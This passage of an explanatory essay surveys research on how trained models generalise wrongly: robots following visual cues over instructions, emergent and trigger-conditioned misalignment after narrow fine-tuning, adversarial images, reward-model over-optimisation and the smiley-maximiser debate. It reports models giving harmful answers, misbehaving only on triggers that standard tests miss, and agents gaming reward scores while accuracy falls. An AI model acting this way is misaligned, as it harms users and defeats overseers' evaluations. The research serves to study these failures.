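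In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Neither was obviously the correct target, because training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, just as training on portraits does not determine the label of a smiley icon. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

### Robots that follow the scenery

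Robots now use vision-language-action models, which combine a language model with camera input so that a person can state the task in words. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models follow the instruction or the visual setting. They trained each model on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, such as a camera angle. They then swapped the cues, so that the instruction named one task and the cue matched the other.

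The table shows results for five models in simulation, where the two tasks had very different camera angles. The last column gives the number of attempts at the task that the camera angle suggested.

| Model | Success, usual pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Followed the cue, swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
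| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

Both kinds of failure seen in CoinRun also appear here. When the pairs were swapped, π0 almost always attempted the wrong task. SmolVLA never did, but it still failed nine times out of ten, so it had mostly lost the skill.

The researchers then used a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. They trained it on 100 demonstrations of each task, with purple cups always going left and green cups right. When they swapped the colours, SmolVLA-V1 still followed the instruction successfully in 57.5% of trials and followed the colour in 17.5%. In a second version, every purple-cup demonstration also had a blue towel in the background. After training on these demonstrations, the same model succeeded in every trial with the usual pairs, but followed the visual cue instead of the instruction in every trial with swapped pairs. These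 figures come from one trained network per condition and 40 swapped trials each.

All the models in a given comparison learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. General ability didn't predict the outcome either. The researchers built a version of SmolVLA around Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark score of the vision-language models they tried, but this version often followed the cue. To trace the cause, they blocked one source of information at a time inside the networks. In the early layers of every model they examined, the picture pushed the planned action towards the cue. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but in the models that followed cues the correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

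To fix this, Gerigk and colleagues added a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the picture alone, and trained the visual part of the network to make that classifier fail. This makes the picture unreliable for identifying the task, so the instruction becomes a better guide. With this change, π0's success on swapped pairs rose from 0% to 48%, and the model stopped following the cue. As with the birds, the network retained the information, since a simple classifier could still identify the task from its visual features afterwards.

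The remedy needs no description of the cue, but the researchers chose the remedy's strength using results on swapped pairs. A developer who doesn't know the cue doesn't have those results, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem with earlier methods. The experiments also used only two tasks at a time, with cues that identified the task perfectly. They show how completely a cue can displace an instruction, but not how often this happens to robots trained on many tasks in varied rooms.

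### Sentence patterns as a cue

Language models can rely on grammar in the way image classifiers rely on backgrounds. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same pattern.

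To test this in a controlled experiment, they fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo-2, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were facts from Wikipedia, grouped by kind, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, and each kind always appeared in its own sentence pattern. The researchers then tested the models on the facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject area. These are the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion adjustable numbers.

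| Wording of the test | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words from training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

When the pattern changed, the model gave about half as many correct answers, although it had learned the facts. Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed its score, so its answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names. The smaller models had similar results. In the random-words row, the model rarely gave the trained answer, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

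The design probably exaggerates the effect. Shaib and colleagues worded every pattern neutrally, such as "X has an association with Y", so that the words would not reveal the subject area. That left the pattern as one of the few clues to which fact the training data required, whereas ordinary text usually makes this clearer. The experiment is still good evidence that language models can tie knowledge to grammar.

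### Is written-out reasoning a mirage?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before their answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. If a model has learned general steps, it should be able to combine them in new ways. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns of reasoning from the training data. To control that data completely, they trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations on those strings. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

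Each problem applies two operations in a row. On combinations from training, the models got the steps and the answer right 100% of the time. When the researchers trained the models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, the models were right 0.01% of the time. In these failures, the models always wrote the first step correctly and then made a mistake, apparently by continuing as in a combination from training. One of the untrained combinations was moving the letters 13 places twice, which returns the original string.

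In another test, models trained only to change the letters in a string and then rearrange them were asked to rearrange them first. They still changed the letters first, but every answer was correct because both sequences give the same result. Anyone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models had followed the instructions.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters until their working matched the length seen in training.

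Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem in support. It bounds the average loss on new problems by

training loss + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ, between 0 and 1, is the largest difference in the probability that the old and new sources give to any set of problems. For entirely new combinations, Δ is 1, and the bound allows a loss twice as large as the largest possible one. Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it does not predict failure, so the argument depends on the experiments.

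The main objection is that these models were small and had trained on nothing else. Three combinations of two operations give a model little from which to learn a general rule, whereas text from the web describes thousands of procedures combined in many ways. The researchers partly answer this by showing that models they trained from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion adjustable numbers, behaved alike. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems and found similar trends. But fine-tuning on such a narrow set may teach a model to copy the set's patterns. The experiment doesn't show what Qwen3-14B would do if someone explained the two operations and asked for a new combination.

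The models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up only 0.015% of the examples in later training. This suggests that they had already learned something reusable about the operations, which makes the failure seem less deep.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In the experiments described so far, a system applied what it had learned too narrowly or to the wrong target, but training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour far outside that subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without any warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful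 or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, for instance recommending a hired killer to someone tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The 6,000 examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "act like an assistant that harms its users". Neither the examples nor a held-out test of more programming requests would distinguish between them.

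Control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Models did not change in this way when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, say for a security class. The effect also appeared after training on number sequences that included numbers like 666. Another copy of the model had produced these sequences when told to be evil.

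The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and confirmed the effect, then tried 12 openly available models, scoring how each completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly worse in both training runs. Three more did so in one of the two runs.

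### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Betley and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who never includes the trigger gets normal answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such triggers can arise without anyone planting them.

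Researchers fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, and its score on a truthfulness test did not fall. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message "I feel bored" mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry.

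The researchers asked each standard question 100 times. With no misaligned answers in 800, the 3/n rule puts the true rate of misaligned answers below about 0.4%, but only for that mix of questions. The model gives normal answers because the test questions do not mention the sea, so it does not have to detect that it is being tested.

Insecure code produced larger differences. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy that other researchers had proposed. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an added instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations left the same gap between questions with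 and without programming cues.

These remedies did make misaligned answers rarer and may still be worth using, according to the researchers, who also call their experiments small and artificial. But a commercial model's training data would mix a few bad examples with many good ones, and in these experiments standard tests missed the problem when the data was mixed that way.

### Why a narrow change spreads

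One explanation is that the model learns a character. On this view, a model trained on text by many kinds of people can behave like many of them, and insecure code without a warning fits a malicious assistant better than a helpful one. This explains why a stated educational purpose seemed to prevent the effect. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did give misaligned answers when the questions resembled its training prompts, which weakens that evidence. They suggest that a model can learn different characters for different contexts.

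*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to erosion, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away the safe behaviour that developers had trained into the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that began with better behaviour tended to lose more of it. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which hasn't had that training, when they put their questions inside a programming task. The base model gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the finished version did. If it had little safe behaviour to lose, erosion can't be the whole explanation.

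Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to training for too long. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that was not measurably worse than one trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. Betley and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite from the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which continued to learn the task as it became more misaligned. The two groups used different models and tests, so both may be right about the models they studied.

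Stopping early may also hide the problem instead of preventing it. Finding that a model is not measurably worse doesn't show that it is unchanged, because the result depends on the questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, their early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned one. These are the only two models in which they found the effect consistently.

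### Wide generalisation and narrow training

Emergent misalignment is evidence that large models generalise widely, because training on code also changed how they answered questions about boredom and marriage. A model that could learn only surface patterns would have learned only to write bad code. Betley and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in more capable models. It was almost absent in weaker models, but occurred at a rate of about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1.

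Wide generalisation also produces good results. In the sentence-pattern experiment, accuracy on paraphrased facts rose from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest, at least within the familiar subject area. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which language models generalise reliably to new problems that share an underlying structure with old ones. Gerigk and colleagues found that robot models previously trained on varied tasks responded more to instructions from the start.

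These findings are compatible with the failures, most of which followed training on a small, uniform set, such as two robot tasks or one sentence pattern per subject, even when the model had learned from far more varied data before. Training on such a set can make a model use an ability only when a certain cue is present, without removing the ability. The failures are a reason to be careful with narrow fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence about how a leading model of 2026 behaves without it. The best-known commercial models in these experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are no longer among the leading ones.

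### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

A smiley icon is plainly out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on portraits. It is much harder to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for a model trained on a large part of the web. Companies rarely publish their training data, and even when they do, it is too large for anyone to read. The data may contain something very similar to any given test question. Even finding a similar example would not settle whether the question is in-distribution, because a model can do badly on things that appear only rarely in its training data.

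Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by training models from scratch on letter strings, but those models are unlike the ones people use. Most of the other experiments define the shift relative to the fine-tuning set alone. Betley and colleagues call their questions about boredom and husbands out-of-distribution because the 6,000 fine-tuning examples, all about programming, contain nothing like them, but GPT-4o had surely been trained on similar questions earlier. Swapping cues, as in the robot experiments, applies the same idea more cleanly because the instruction and the scene are both familiar and only their combination is new.

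Shaib and colleagues tried to measure the effect in finished models, including some whose training data they could not inspect. They took standard instruction templates for tasks such as deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative. If a model classified a tweet correctly with a template, they treated that template as familiar for that tweet, and otherwise as unfamiliar. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% with the "familiar" templates and 36% with the others.

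The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they cannot confirm that it trained on these templates. How the templates were sorted is a more serious weakness. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a near-copy of it, so this method would produce a gap even if sentence patterns didn't cause the errors. OLMo-2, the one model known to have trained on the templates, also dropped, from 85% to 48%. But with its "familiar" templates it scored only 46% when words were replaced by antonyms and 15% when they were replaced by random words. By the researchers' own criteria, that looks more like reliance on particular words than on grammar. A fairer test would sort the templates by how often they occur with each task in the training data, which is possible for OLMo-2 but not for GPT-4o.

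## What happens when something searches for high-scoring inputs

In most of the tests described so far, the new inputs were not chosen for their scores. A hospital's X-rays, for instance, come from whichever patients need one. An optimiser is anything that uses the score to find or make high-scoring inputs, such as a person, a computer program or the training procedure of another model. If a smile classifier scores one picture in 10,000 far too high, people who show it ordinary pictures will rarely see the error, but an optimiser that tries enough pictures will select that one.

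### The highest of many scores

Suppose a classifier's score for a picture is the person's real happiness plus an error. Happiness and error vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error on a randomly drawn picture is zero on average. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 pictures has an average score of about 4.6, and half of that is error. Happiness and positive error both raise the score, so a search for high scores selects for both and can't separate them.

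The search still helps, because the chosen person's happiness averages 2.3. Problems arise when a few inputs have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is a smiley icon, which always scores 10 but counts as 0 for happiness because nobody is in it.

| Pictures searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average happiness | Chance that the winner is an icon |
|---|---|---|---|
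| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 | over 99.9% |

A held-out test of 1,000 pictures would contain no icon about 90% of the time. Someone who watched only the score would see it improve all the way down the table, although happiness peaks and then falls back to where it began.

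### Images built to fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this kind of search on two trained networks: AlexNet, which recognises the ImageNet classes, and LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images at random, changed it slightly and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image.

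For digits, fewer than 50 generations of this search produced images that look nothing like digits to a person but that LeNet classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. When the program changed pixels one by one, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. When it built images from regular, repeating patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

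Many of the patterned images contain a feature of the object they were classified as. The "starfish" has orange on watery blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. An image can get a high score with only the features that distinguish a class from the others. The drawing method could produce better likenesses, as people had shown by using it on a website to make recognisable pictures, choosing the images they liked.

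Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the images depended on quirks of one network. A second network with the same design and training data, but a different random start, gave the same label to 64% of the ImageNet images. Both networks were at least 99% confident in the shared label for only 6%. When the search used the average scores of three networks with different designs, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. Some of the weaknesses therefore come from what networks learn in common, and others are specific to a single network.

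One remedy is to give the fooling images their own class and retrain the network. With LeNet, this still failed after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. With AlexNet, adding 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website into the new "fooling" class. It had learned the style of the drawing method, so a search that draws in another way might still fool it.

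Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that an ordinary classifier divides up the space of all possible images, and the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond any real example. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself is could lower its confidence when the image is improbable. No such model could handle ImageNet in 2014. The generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 do handle photographs, but they would also need to check whether even the best label's error is unusually large.

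### Features that people cannot see

Unlike a fooling image, which can start from random noise, an adversarial example starts from a real photograph, altered so slightly that people notice no difference, although the classifier changes its label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label. Researchers had often treated such examples as accidents of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

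Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each input x. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

average of [the smallest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] > 0

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both reduce the average error.

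To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new label for each training picture, usually a wrong one, and altered the picture slightly until a trained classifier gave it that label. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the new labels. To a person, this training set looks mislabeled. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures with their correct labels.

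| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the test dogs cats. The network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something in the alterations that also occurs in ordinary pictures.

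Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls some of the exceptions "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular network that don't correspond to any feature of the data. Researchers also disagree about how alien the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, they should be enough for learning good general representations.

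A smile classifier can score well on held-out images partly by relying on patterns that anyone searching for errors can reverse. Training against small alterations makes networks harder to fool in that way. It would not determine how the classifier labels a smiley icon, because the icon's upturned curve is large, plainly visible and hard to remove with a small change.

### Scores that train language models

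The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. People are too slow to judge every answer, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores, which amounts to a search. Like any other classifier, a reward model can learn shortcut rules. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies.

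Measuring the damage would normally take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for people. It supplied the labels from which they trained other reward models, the proxies. They optimised answers against a proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In either case, enough optimisation could make the gold score fall while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

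R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With natural logarithms, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the whole gain has gone at d = e^(α/β). That is always about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak, or 7.4 times as far in KL divergence.

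In practice, developers have no gold model, so they can find the peak only by collecting new judgements during training. The coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no equally clear law for the amount of preference data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports the same rise and fall with methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the preferences. Quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the general shape has better support than the exact equation.

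*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows that the effect persists with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. As a model trained on medical questions, its gold score on a different set of medical questions rose for about 240 steps, reaching 31.2%. By step 600 the gold score had fallen below that level, while the training score had climbed to 72%. In a science version of the experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

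*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose published checkpoints showed no early improvement. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model gave wrong answers to 141 of 320 questions that it had answered correctly beforehand, and only 4 answers had changed from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

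Searching for high scores can also make a score unreliable even if it wasn't learned from examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a question-answering agent that received separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stood at about 0.50. The agent collected points that its designers had made available without requiring a correct answer, and nothing was misclassified.

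Searching with an imperfect score does not always make true quality peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Such a score still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the best of n cannot do harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who identified conditions under which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. In the invented example above, quality would keep rising if there were no icons. The outcome depends on whether the search can reach the inputs with the largest errors.

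### The smiley scenario since 2011

Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's proposal in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He repeated that the training examples might not exclude smiley icons, and added that even a flawless smile detector would be the wrong goal. A machine that maximised the detector's output would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed, whatever those people's lives were like.

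The risk from icons is worse because they need so little matter. A one-milligram icon needs one seventy-millionth of the matter in a 70-kilogram person. Suppose a machine adds up smile scores, and its detector gives an icon only 1% of the score of a real smile. A given amount of matter then yields 700,000 times as much score in icons as in people. A detector that merely gives a higher score to real faces therefore doesn't protect against this kind of search.

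In *The Value Loading Problem*, an essay for the website Edge, Yudkowsky (2015) repeated his warning that a machine's early success at making people smile would be misleading. Suppose a machine maximises a score, U, while the real value of the result is V. While the machine is weak, it chooses the plan with the highest U from a small set, and tests show that this plan also has a high V. When more plans become available, the highest U can only stay the same or go up, but the V of the chosen plan may rise or fall, because the tests measured V only for the winners from the small set. If engineers forbid each bad plan they notice, the search moves to the best plan still allowed, which may be nearly the same. LeNet's 15 rounds of retraining followed that pattern. The experiments with reward models also show early gains followed by decline, but they concern answers to questions, a far less extreme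 case than a machine filling a galaxy with smileys.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects all such scenarios as incoherent. Like Hibbard, he sees a contradiction in a machine that is both superintelligent and fooled by smileys. He argues that the scenarios depend on a hidden assumption, the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which a machine that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning went wrong, even when its designers protest. He argues that a highly intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its searches have to be cut short. Loosemore concludes that it would notice that this knowledge contradicts the doctrine and redesign itself to be safe.

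Loosemore also proposes "checking code" that compares the machine's goal with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. His objection is fair if the machine must always consult them before acting, but it fails in Yudkowsky's example, where the programmers' satisfaction is one more quantity to maximise.

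The argument from fallibility is weaker. A machine that maximises a smile score makes no error of reasoning when it chooses icons, because icons do score highest. It may have accurate beliefs about what its designers meant instead, but these change its choice only if its goal refers to what they meant. Yudkowsky traces the point to the philosopher David Hume, who noted that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is. A machine's preferences contain information that its beliefs do not supply, so better beliefs alone need not correct them.

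Loosemore expects safety from a different kind of mind, which he calls swarm relaxation. In it, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints, and no single statement of a goal decides everything. He points out that the world had about seven billion such minds, all of them people, but no generally intelligent machine of the logical kind. Today's language models are more like his swarm than like the logical machine, yet reward over-optimisation still occurs in them. The training procedure does the maximising, so the model can arrive at a bad answer without reasoning from an explicit goal.

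### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

Katja Grace raised a different objection in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a machine's goal left out boredom, for example, the best future by its standard might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that one could equally call faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks that generate faces don't leave out noses. The eight unselected generated faces she showed all looked normal, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

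Grace argued that people leave out whole components when they write a list from memory, whereas a network that learns from examples makes small errors that shrink with more data. People's values also differ, so a machine might be acceptable if its values were no further from ours than our neighbours' are. The question is how close its values need to be.

Her evidence does count against one older worry. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky described the real problem as communication, because no training data could fully convey a category like "good". Networks have since learned complicated human categories much better than one would expect from that essay.

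Critics of the comparison replied that a face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture that resembles its training pictures, rather than searching for the highest face score. Setting every number to its most probable value produces an ordinary face. To find the most face-like picture possible, one would have to search for the picture that a face-scoring network rates highest, as Nguyen and colleagues did for starfish and baseballs. One can't infer much about that maximum from a small average error on typical faces. In the invented example, the icons raise the average score by only 0.001, yet a long search finds only icons.

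Defenders of the comparison answered that a machine could make plans the way a generator makes pictures. It would draw from plans that resemble those people make, and favour the better ones. Developers of language models already do something similar when they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximise (average score) − λ × (KL divergence from the original)

The solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the example with the invented pictures, icons make up about 1% of the output when λ is 2, 45% when λ is 1, and 99.9% when λ is 0.5. Only the strength of the search changes across the three cases, while the classifier and its errors stay the same.

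Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they searched by following the network's gradients. Penalising extreme pixel values made the images more recognisable and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

Restraint limits how much the search can gain. With λ at 2, the average happiness in the example is only about 0.5, compared with 2.1 for the best of 1,000 pictures. Critics add that many people hope to use machines for things very unlike what people have done before, which a machine held close to familiar plans could not do. Others answer that a planner can learn from its own results and reach new plans step by step, as people do. The scorer would then have to be retrained along the way, because each step moves the plans further from the examples the scorer learned from.

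### Whether knowing what people mean is enough

Hibbard, Loosemore and Yudkowsky can all accept that a sufficiently capable machine would know that people don't regard an icon as a happy person. They disagree about whether that knowledge would govern what the machine does. The knowledge has no influence in Hibbard's 2001 design, but it has a great deal if the system must consult people before acting and cannot neglect that duty to get a higher score.

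A middle course is to use a model that understands people as the judge, so that its knowledge is built into the score. Reward models already go some way towards this. Those of Gao and colleagues were large language models fine-tuned to predict preferences, and optimising against them still led to over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a judge that reasons better is not necessarily harder to exploit, and that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. None of these experiments tested the arrangement Loosemore had in mind, in which the system stops and asks before it acts on a high score.

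## Why the failure is hard to find before deployment

Developers usually treat two trained systems with the same held-out score as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested this assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training the same system many times and changing only its random starting point.

### Same score, different behaviour

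A neural network starts with random numbers, which training then adjusts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, each starting from different random numbers. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of the copies score within about 0.2 points of the average on the standard test, but anywhere from about 15% to 24% on pixelated pictures.

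The researchers found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained copies of it to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and all the copies did about equally well on the standard test, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then ran a stress test to measure how strongly each copy's ratings linked occupations to gender. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so a developer who picked a copy by its score on the standard test could have ended up with either a weak or a strong gender association.

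D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out data. Some of these systems may work well in use while others fail. The tumour classifiers that did equally well at familiar hospitals but very differently at a new one are an example. Colored MNIST has a different problem, because following colour was close to the best rule for the training data and ordinary training would find it from almost any starting point.

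Training several copies of a classifier can reveal the problem, because copies that give different labels to the same picture can't all be right. But agreement between copies is much weaker evidence that they are right. If the training method's inductive bias favours the curve rule, all 50 copies of a smile classifier may wrongly accept a smiley icon.

### Rare cases in large tests

A larger held-out test makes the average score more precise, but it may still contain no examples of a rare kind of input. Suppose one in 100,000 of the pictures that people send to a smile classifier is an icon. The chance that a random test of 10,000 pictures contains no icons is

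(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

The engineers would need about 300,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of including even one icon. If the classifier then mislabelled that icon, its score would fall by about 0.0003 percentage points.

Measuring the classifier's accuracy on icons takes even more pictures. By the 3/n rule, 30 icons with no errors would show that the error rate on icons is probably below 10%. A random sample would need about three million pictures to contain 30 icons, and someone would have to label them all, though anyone who had thought of icons could collect 30 in an afternoon. Once deployed, a service that receives a million pictures a day would process about ten icons daily.

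The effort of testing for a rare case is therefore a minor obstacle once someone has identified it. Most of the methods below are meant to find problems that nobody has thought of yet.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data for a person to check, without changing the classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the most popular detectors, which use information from the trained classifier itself. Two scoring rules represent the main approaches.

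Maximum softmax probability uses the classifier's confidence. The classifier gives every class c a probability, and the score is the largest of these:

s(x) = largest p(c | x) over all classes c

With a threshold of 70%, the detector would pass a photograph that the classifier labels "smile" with 97% confidence and flag one that it labels "smile" with 55%. This simple rule does about as well as more elaborate ones.

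Mahalanobis distance uses the features in the network's second-to-last layer, written e(x). Engineers first compute the average features μ_c for each class and a table Σ of how much the features normally vary, alone and together. The distance of a new input is

d(x) = smallest value of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over all classes c

If the features vary independently, the detector's total is the sum of the squares of each feature's distance from the class average, measured in standard deviations. A feature 4 standard deviations from the average adds 16 to the total, while a feature 0.5 standard deviations away adds only 0.25. The detector flags inputs with a large total.

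Neither rule measures whether an input comes from a new source. Low confidence means the classifier is nearly undecided between its labels. A faint half-smile in an ordinary portrait can cause low confidence, while an icon with a clear upturned curve may get 99%. Distance depends on the features the network learned, and training favors only features that help separate the training classes.

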